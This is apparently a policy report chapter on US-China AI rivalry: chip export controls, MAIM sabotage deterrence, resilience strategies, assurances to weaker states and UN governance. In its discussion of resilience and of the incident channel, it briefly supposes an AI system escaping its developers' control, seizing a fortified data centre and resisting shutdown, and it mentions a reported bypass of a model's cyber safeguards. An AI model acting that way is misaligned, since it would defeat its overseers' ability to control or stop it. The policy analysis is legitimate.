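On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against such rentals. It took effect three days later. The main provisions, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explain them, are these:

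- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries.
- Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences.
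- Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.
- A licence is also necessary if someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates it to about 750 H100s or H200s. Both figures can be right, because newer chips are more than twice as fast as the H100 or H200.

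At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit is low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model on one permitted rental. The same chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in 39 days. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work, which should prevent a company from splitting a large training run among several providers. But a company that rented 700 H100s at each of 40 unconnected sites could perhaps legally use all 28,000 chips to answer customers' questions.

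Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to regulate remote rentals of AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. The House passed a bill to do this in January 2026. BIS now says its rules have covered such rentals since 2023. If a court agreed, many deals that looked legal at the time would have been violations.

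The rule may also be hard to enforce. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, can check a customer's registration papers, but a Chinese company could rent through a local firm whose owners look independent. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. In his written statement, he conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone. Location checks would show that a chip was still in Johor but not who was using it.

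### China's response

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). China then held back. Two days later Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and China's account of their meeting did not mention chips (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

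On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. Chipmakers and armed forces need these metals, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension end. Hindustan Times quoted Zhou Mi, a commerce ministry researcher, as saying China was showing some patience but had many options.

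Much of this restraint could end early in 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January, the minerals suspension on 27 January and the grace period for data centres in mid-February. Zhou said China's response would depend on how badly the rule hurt Chinese companies, which nobody will know until the United States starts to enforce it.

### The case for controls and the case against

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that America's lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained" (ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes selling chips to China because he thinks sales would boost Chinese industry (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks bans force companies such as Huawei to improve,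 while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both executives' positions also suit their companies, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

The H200 episode counts against the strongest form of both predictions. Sales cannot make China dependent if Beijing limits what its companies may buy, and the ban did not start China's search for its own supply if that search continues after the ban is lifted. The ban may still have made the search more urgent. Chinese leaders saw in 2022 that Washington could cut them off, and they would remember this even if Washington later licensed sales.

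Rubio was talking about controls on the machines that make chips. Those controls make it harder for Chinese factories to supply customers, whereas a ban on chips guarantees those factories customers. Someone could therefore accept Huang's argument about chips and still support strict controls on machines, and that combination would come closest to producing the dependence Huang wants.

It is hard to say how much of the American lead comes from the controls. On AISI's hacking tests, the gap between closed models and leading open ones shrank while the controls were in force, so the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from catching up. The gap might have shrunk faster without them. A chip shortage should also affect how many people a country can serve with AI, and how many experiments it can run, more than whether it can train one good model.

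The controls also make cooperation on safety harder. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials were already complaining about technology restrictions. Officials who see Washington limit the chips China can buy, and then the chips it can rent, have reason to suspect that an agreed limit on training runs would be the next step in the same policy. This suspicion is more plausible because the Treasury leads the AI dialogue with China and also helped write the November rule. Controls can still coexist with talks, as they did in Shenzhen, but they probably make Beijing less willing to open its data centres to American inspectors.

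### Trading chips for safety commitments

The United States has chips that Chinese companies want, and it would like China to test models for dangerous abilities, report incidents and delay the release of risky weights. Some American writers therefore propose offering access to chips in exchange for such measures. Friedman suggests relief from export controls for countries that comply with limited inspections, and IFP's argument that a lead gives Washington leverage supports a similar approach.

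Opponents in Washington object that the bargain is unequal. China could keep using the chips for years after delivery even if it soon abandoned its promises, and outsiders could not yet check most promises about what Chinese computers are running. Some of the commitments would also benefit China even if it received nothing in return. If Beijing already wants to keep terrorists from using Chinese models, offering chips for that commitment might teach Chinese negotiators to withhold other measures until they were offered something for those too.

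Beijing has its own reasons to refuse a deal in which Washington supplies chips only while China follows certain safety rules. Such a deal would confirm the fear that safety rules are a tool for containing China, and it would leave Chinese companies exposed to the next change in American policy. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it doesn't value older chips enough to make political concessions for them. It would probably want Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Trump told Fox News in November that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, but by then they too would give Washington less leverage.

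Washington could reduce its risk by delivering chips in instalments. If it promised 600,000 chips in twelve equal monthly batches and China broke the agreement after six, China would keep 300,000 and not receive the rest. But American leverage would shrink with each batch and disappear after the last.

Rented computing avoids this problem because the owner can cut off access at any time. The November rule already allows BIS to grant licences, so the United States could in principle let a Chinese company rent 20,000 chips in Malaysia for as long as the company tested its models and reported serious incidents. Inspectors would also find it much easier to work in a Malaysian data centre than in a Chinese one. China would be unlikely to put military or other sensitive work there, and it might refuse on principle to let Washington control access. But Chinese companies were renting such chips until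 November, even though they knew that a rule like this one might come.

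## Threats of sabotage, and resilience as an alternative

Export controls can slow a rival's AI project, but a government that expected the project to succeed anyway might try to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that fear of such sabotage could keep either superpower from trying to dominate the other with AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a nuclear attack by either side would have brought a devastating reply. Researchers at RAND have responded with strategies that rely on resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack or accident and recover afterwards.

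### How the threat is meant to work

Suppose the United States starts a huge project to build superintelligence before anyone else. Chinese leaders would fear its success, which might soon give the United States weapons that China could not resist. They would also fear that the Americans would lose control of their AI, which could harm China too. China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it was finished, and American leaders who understood this would have little reason to start it. The same reasoning would deter China from starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence needs no treaty, because it works as soon as both governments recognise their situation.

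They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", the full automation of AI research that Plan A would ban. If automation made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

Sabotage looks feasible to them because frontier data centres are large and above ground, where no country can currently defend them from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. The authors arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe:

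| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, spying on employees' devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Missile strikes on a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Strikes on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

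They expect that states would rarely need missiles.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

The proposal calls for governments to discuss this escalation ladder in advance, so that each would recognise a cyberattack on a training run as a limited response and not as the start of a war. Covert sabotage fits this plan badly. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes sabotage harder to detect. But if engineers mistake it for a software bug, their government receives no warning. They may also blame an ordinary bug on sabotage, and their government may then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

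Another proposal is to build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. The world's largest cluster of data centres is already in the suburbs of Washington, so the proposal would mostly apply to new sites. Distance would save lives in an attack, but it could also make an attack more tempting, since a government that expected to kill few people might expect milder retaliation.

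Hendrycks and colleagues also want mutual transparency, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. Their template is the Open Skies Treaty, under which member countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. They think the threat of sabotage would give each state the leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was building a forbidden model.

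Finally, they want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres against attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

### When an attack pays

A simple inequality captures the choice facing a government that is considering sabotage. Let q be the chance that the rival's project will bring a decisive advantage, s the chance that sabotage will stop it, L the government's loss if the project succeeds, and E the expected cost of retaliation. An attack pays when

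q × s × L > E

Suppose, for illustration, that L = 100, s = 0.5 and E = 10. Nobody knows the real values. The attack is then worthwhile when q is above 0.2. A government that also feared a loss of control would add the chance of that to q, so it might attack a project even if it thought the project was unlikely to bring its rival dominance.

Other values give very different thresholds:

| Situation | s | L | E | Attack pays when q exceeds |
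|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Covert cyberattack, less effective but hard to trace | 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Victim has spare sites and saved copies | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Attacker could better withstand the rival's success | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Victim threatens massive retaliation | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | Never |

Covert attacks that take few resources would be worth trying even against projects that are probably harmless, which is a drawback of the advice to develop more such attacks. A credible threat of massive retaliation would prevent needless attacks, but it would also remove the deterrent that MAIM depends on.

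A government has to estimate q from poor information. For example, it might have to judge a rival's project on 100 occasions, in 10 of which the project really would bring a decisive advantage. Its spies raise the alarm in 8 of those 10 cases, but also in 18 of the 90 harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of a real threat is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31%. This is above the 20% threshold, so the government attacks after every alarm. It makes 18 needless attacks and misses two real threats, even though it reasoned correctly from the information it had.

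If inspections let the attacker recognise 9 of the 10 dangerous projects with only two false alarms, it would make two needless attacks and miss one threat. Better information helps far more here than better weapons would, because a perfect weapon (s = 1) would lower the threshold to 10% and still leave all 18 needless attacks.

### Misjudging a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example of a false alarm in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Analysts could also miss a real advance if it came from a new algorithm. Arnold points out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior policymakers and many AI developers in the United States.

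Even accurate reports might arrive too late if progress came in bursts. Work spread across many laboratories is also harder to follow. Spying can provoke the rival, since an agent who learns how far a laboratory has got may also steal its methods. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories are poorly secured and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) concede in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that poor information makes conflict more likely. They say this is true of any race to superintelligence, and that governments would spy on and threaten each other's projects even without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create governments' fear of each other's projects. But a government that has prepared its attacks and publicly promised to use them will find it harder to wait for better evidence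 before attacking.

Some researchers at American institutes doubt that q will ever be high. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no country could gain absolute power at a single moment (in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). He reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most accounts suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

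If Mazarr is right, neither government currently has much reason to attack. That would help explain why, as David Abecassis noted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), nobody had observed threats or sabotage against AI projects beyond export controls. Secrecy could also explain this, since a successful covert attack can look like an ordinary chip failure. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the calm to end if a recursion begins, because a lead of a few months could then grow very quickly. A leader who shares their expectation may act on it even if Mazarr's forecast is correct.

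### Where to draw a red line

For a threat to deter, the other side has to know what would trigger it. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a country takes many small steps towards the forbidden act, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same criticism in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Banning particular abilities would not help much, because a model built for ordinary programming would probably also be better at AI research.

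Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line, which is crossed when large numbers of AI systems engineer their successors without human help. Abecassis thinks this comes so late that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, because nobody has seen AI systems do this.

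They also argue that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But Wildeford and Delaney argue from the same American policy that China would risk nuclear war if it attacked a US data centre, and that its leaders might prefer to accept American dominance. Both arguments can be right, but together they favour the country that owns the data centre, because a vague nuclear threat would protect an American AI project from sabotage at least as well as a vague threat of sabotage would restrain it.

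Transparency could make red lines clearer, but Abecassis argues that using threats of sabotage to get it is circular. A state would threaten sabotage to win inspections, yet without inspections it would not know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to accept some openness because the alternative is an unrestrained race. This is plausible if each side fears the race more than exposing its own projects.

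Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can count. But governments would have to give up many useful applications of advanced AI, and almost every large technology company would already be close to the line. His proposal therefore resembles a treaty to limit AI development, enforced by the threat of sabotage.

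Leaders may not know their own red lines until they face a crisis. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse deciding whether to act against a Chinese AGI project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a suitable RAND format in which participants discuss an invented AI crisis with a simulated national security adviser. An exercise with only American players could reveal disagreements in Washington, but it would be poor evidence of how Beijing would respond.

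### Restoring what sabotage destroys

Software is easy to copy, so a developer can recover from much of the damage. Abecassis notes that engineers track a model's performance closely during training and could return to an earlier saved version if an attacker spoiled the current one. Hardware is harder to replace, but an attacker would have more trouble hitting all of it at once. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. Mazarr doubts that either superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

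In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. He calls this a limited sample, and players face none of the consequences that would worry a real president. Still, the pattern resembles a theoretical result in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the paper's simplest model, cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

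Hendrycks and colleagues predict a stand-off in which the threat of sabotage alone is enough, so a world of constant sabotage would be a partial failure of their theory. It might still serve their purpose by narrowing the gap between rivals. If one country is eight months ahead and sabotage sets it back six, its rival has only two months to make up. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts the theft of weights as sabotage because it also narrows the gap. But stolen weights give the thief a dangerous model, and a thief with poor security may lose it to someone else.

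A country threatened with sabotage may also have little incentive to stop. RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the country would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. The warnings could also steer it towards less risky methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival and gather information about it, but those benefits fall well short of a stable balance.

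### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could see an attack coming, knew who had launched it and could be confident of striking back. AI projects offer none of this certainty. Mazarr goes further and says that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither superpower being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both being able to strike first against AI projects.

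Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear parallel a teaching device. They say MAIM can work without retaliation, and even if the victim cannot identify the attacker, because the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent. They compare it instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection that MAIM lacks the conditions for nuclear deterrence, but it also means that the long nuclear peace is no evidence for MAIM. The Iranian comparison is not reassuring either, because the United States still ended up at war with Iran in 2026, and China, unlike Iran, has hundreds of nuclear warheads with which to answer an attack.

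### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to strike back, as missiles on submarines would. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They think the United States should prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without staking its security on winning the race or trying to slow it.

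Their strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack could not do lasting damage to its technological progress, and develop counters to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. Spare power supplies and copies of model weights in separate places would plausibly help with the first. If a rival's AI became better at finding submarines, the United States could invest in quieter vessels or decoys.

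In the inequality, resilient American data centres reduce s, China's chance of successful sabotage. American countermeasures reduce L for the United States, because a Chinese breakthrough would do it less harm. If s were 0.2 and L were 40, the expected benefit of an attack would be at most 8, which would not justify an attack that brought retaliation with a harm of 10. But American countermeasures do not reduce L for China, which would fall only if China built its own countermeasures or came to believe that Washington would not exploit its lead.

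Mazarr's related proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to address this fear. The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other, and the United States would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience throughout society, including much better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice in working while systems are down. Most of these measures would be useful even if superintelligence were never built, because they would also help against criminals and accidents.

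Jackson argues on economic grounds that if AI accidents are common, the country that copes best with them may overtake one that developed stronger models first, because small advantages in resilience compound. Suppose two countries start level and each gain 10% a year from AI, but accidents reduce one country's growth by four percentage points and the other's by only one. After 20 years, the more resilient country would be about 75% ahead. These growth rates are invented, but the example shows why a government might spend money on resilience for its own benefit.

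Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily fortified race for superintelligence would cause panic. A hardened data centre could look to Beijing like preparation for a bid for dominance, which would raise its estimate of q while lowering s. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and took over the data centre, the fortifications would also make it harder for outsiders to shut the system down. Resilience therefore offers less protection against loss of control than against foreign attack. Mazarr's programme includes research on alignment and control, and his strategy depends heavily on that research succeeding if AI improves faster than he expects.

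### What each strategy requires of rivals

| | Diplomacy | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Talks on the escalation ladder and red lines; an understanding against fortified data centres | Checks that distinguish dangerous research from ordinary services, with results in time to act |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Mutual promises not to attack AI projects | Good intelligence on the rival's progress; some evidence that it is keeping its promise |
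| AGI Rideout | Little at first, beyond explaining that the defences are not part of a bid for dominance | Little at first, though countermeasures require warning of new weapons |

Rideout is the easiest for one country to start alone. A country could also begin MAIM alone, through spying and sabotage, but the steps that might keep it from causing a war need a rival's cooperation. A promise not to attack AI projects would be almost impossible to verify, because a government could keep malicious software hidden in a rival's power grid while insisting it would never use the software. The promise might still have some value as a public standard, especially if leaders repeated it before building new defences.

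A register of data centres, kept so that chips can be counted, would reassure a rival that no secret project was under way, but it would also give the rival's armed forces a list of targets. Under MAIM, states accept this vulnerability. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hardening and concealing parts of the AI system, but concealment would defeat the inspections. A better compromise would be to declare all the sites and spread the chips among them. Provided that inspectors can visit every site, they can count the chips in twenty declared data centres as easily as in one, and twenty are much harder to destroy.

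MAIM could also weaken the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. If each government routinely damaged the other's training runs in secret, neither would readily believe a message saying that an AI agent had escaped by accident. A promise not to sabotage AI projects would make such messages more credible, at least until someone discovered a violation.

Agreements between the United States and China would not resolve other nuclear powers' concerns. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a country has little AI progress to lose, so the threat of sabotage in return would do little to deter it. If the United States and China strengthened their defences, it might even act before those defences were complete, unless it had some assurance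 that the leading powers would not use their advantage against it.

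## Assurances and shared benefits for states that are behind

Even if governments reported every AI incident and no spy copied a model, the United States and perhaps China could still gain lasting military and economic power over everyone else. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has roughly 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%, according to a UN report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

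States that are behind have two fears. A nuclear power may fear attack, if it thinks the leading state could one day use AI to disarm it. A small country is more likely to fear dependence, because a foreign government could cut off the models that its hospitals and tax office use. Each fear needs its own remedy, since a promise never to strike first would not keep the hospitals running and cheap access to models would not protect missile submarines. The remedies can also conflict, because the more a country relies on the leader's models, the more harm the leader can do by taking them away.

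### What a leader could offer

| Offer | What the recipient gets | What it can check | What discourages withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to use a lead for coercion | A public statement, perhaps a law | Past conduct, but not future intentions | Damage to the leader's reputation |
| Guaranteed access to models or compute | Use of the leader's models or chips | Whether the service works today | Lost sales; nobody can recall a local copy |
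| Share in revenue | Yearly payments | Company accounts, unless firms shift income abroad | Very little, unless the leader pays in advance |
| Joint project | Seats on the board, places for engineers | Work inside the project, but not secret work elsewhere | The leader's need for its partners' money, sites or equipment |
| Shared control of data centres | Power to watch or stop what the chips do | The number of chips and, with better technology, their work | Chips on territory the leader doesn't control |

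A share of revenue is easy to understand but probably the weakest of these. If the leader's AI companies earned $1 trillion a year and paid 2% into a fund, the fund would receive $20 billion, or about $3 for each person in low- and middle-income countries. The payments would grow with the industry, but the leader could end them by repealing one law. Giving other countries shares in the companies would not solve the problem, because the leader could freeze those shares if relations broke down, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

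Joint projects have a similar history. In the 1970s Iran lent money for Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and acquired an indirect 10% stake. After the 1979 revolution the partners were in dispute for more than a decade, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. A partner in an AI project might gain more, since its engineers would take home what they had learned.

### How Washington withdrew two models

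A leader has a commitment problem when it wants others to believe a promise that it may later have good reason to break. For example, a hypothetical hospital group in Nairobi signed a contract in early June 2026 to read scans with Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful widely available model. The hospitals could test the service every day and would have found nothing wrong.

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that export controls now applied to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026), and the company said it had to switch off both models for everyone. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls and that the company had restored global access to Fable 5. Lutnick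 said officials had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 1 July).

The hospitals would have lost the model for about 18 days. Their contract would have been little help, because Anthropic was obeying its government, which had promised the hospitals nothing. They could have switched to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the US government's order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities, so the order was apparently not an attempt to coerce anyone. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's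 position.

A leading state's promise to share access to its AI models is harder to make credible because the state may have good reasons to withdraw access. No responsible government would guarantee access to a model regardless of what flaws were discovered, so any guarantee needs a security exception, and a recipient cannot easily tell a real emergency from a pretext. An agreement could narrow the exception by, for example, requiring the leading state to give written reasons, keep the previous model running and accept a neutral panel's ruling within 30 days. The leading state could still ignore the panel, but other countries would then know that it had broken its word.

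### If only the United States had powerful AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) examines how the United States could ease rivals' fear of attack by convincing them in advance that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The aim is to give them less reason to start a preventive war. The paper combines research on how states make believable promises with a set of small mathematical games. It does not predict what would happen if the United States alone had powerful AI.

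In these games, the US government is either restrained or aggressive, and only the government itself knows which. It signals that it will show restraint. A rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack at once. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. In one version, breaking the promise costs the United States an amount m, for instance in lost reputation, and using the advantage is worth V to an aggressive government. That government keeps its promise only if

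m ≥ V

If V is 100 and m is 20, an aggressive government will promise restraint, wait for its advantage and then break the promise for a net gain of 80. A restrained government would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. Spending money up front to prove good intentions does not help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would spend just as much.

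Patell and Guest add that a penalty which seems enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also point out that governments change, so one president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next will do.

They suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, give Congress more say over first strikes and tighten oversight of secret weapons programmes. Each measure would make it somewhat harder or more damaging for the United States to break a promise. However, a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

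Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and an escrow of AI chips. Under the escrow, the United States would keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. American forces might try to recapture them, but they would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. It is also hard to say how many chips would be enough. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a scheme today, and are not sure that it should.

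Their conclusion is more hopeful when rivals are uncertain. To justify a preventive war, a rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use the advantage to destroy the rival. Suppose the rival gives each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, so the chance of all three is 12.5%. If the rival rates the harm from being destroyed at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 10, the expected harm from waiting is 12.5, so it attacks. If American assurances lower only the last probability, to 30%, the expected harm from waiting falls to 7.5 and the rival waits. These numbers are invented, but they show how even weak assurances could prevent a war. Such assurances would do much less to dissuade a rival that was already sure all three were true.

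### Multi-sovereign control of compute

In the most ambitious form of shared control, many governments would control the same chips through an international organisation, which would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure sites and coordinate development there. The organisation would at first make decisions as the European Coal and Steel Community did. Six countries used that body in the 1950s to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none could rearm in secret.

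The organisation could cut off access to its chips and models. Each member state could also monitor the sites and stop dangerous work, usually through a collective off-switch but in extreme cases by acting alone. These national powers are also meant to keep the organisation itself from becoming tyrannical. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by contrast, only states strong enough to sabotage a rival have influence.

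This would address both fears, since no country could secretly use the shared chips to build weapons or cut the others off by itself. But the leader would have to give up most of its advantage, and countries would still need to find chips outside the system. The off-switch could also cause needless shutdowns. If each of 20 members could use it alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for political gain, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be about 33% a year. Requiring three members to agree would cut this to less than 1% if members' decisions were independent. The real figure would be higher because allies often share intelligence and fears.

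Supporters want France, the United Kingdom and the European Union to start by forming a coalition open to any country. They also want them to announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, when they might intervene against a dangerous AI project. The US and Chinese governments would pay attention because France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but a threat against an ally's data centres would be hard to believe and could damage the alliance on which European defence depends.

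### Middle powers and developing countries

Most middle powers are trying to rely less on foreign AI. Chatham House expects governments to favour domestic suppliers, and warns that buyers may have to forgo the most advanced systems as a result. Hosting foreign data centres brings local capacity sooner but carries security risks. In early 2026 Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the Gulf Arab states, partly to undermine those states' plans to diversify their economies through AI.

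Some middle powers also supply things that the leaders need, such as ASML's machines from the Netherlands and memory chips from South Korea. A leader that depends on such suppliers has a practical reason to keep its promises to them. This dependence is probably a better safeguard than reputation, but it would weaken if AI helped the leader replace their products. The US-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, gained ten partners in June, including the Netherlands and the EU. Membership could give partners influence in Washington or make it harder for them to withhold supplies.

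Poorer countries have less to bargain with. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that they often rely on technology they cannot build, inspect or audit. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, wants existing promises backed by money and measurable progress (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)). Most offers so far are voluntary. In February, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of India's AI summit, which took note of a charter on access to AI resources. The declaration calls the charter "voluntary and non-binding" (Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026)).

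China presents itself as the alternative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered there. The conference in Shanghai called for countries of the Global South to benefit equally from AI (EIN Presswire's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026)). A country with both American and Chinese suppliers would be harder to coerce if it could switch between them quickly. For example, if its hospitals took two years to change systems, the second supplier would be little help in a six-month dispute.

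### The United Nations in 2026

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies for AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region, assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and other groups. The panel's preliminary report of 1 July covers seven areas, from AI science to human rights. The report says policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

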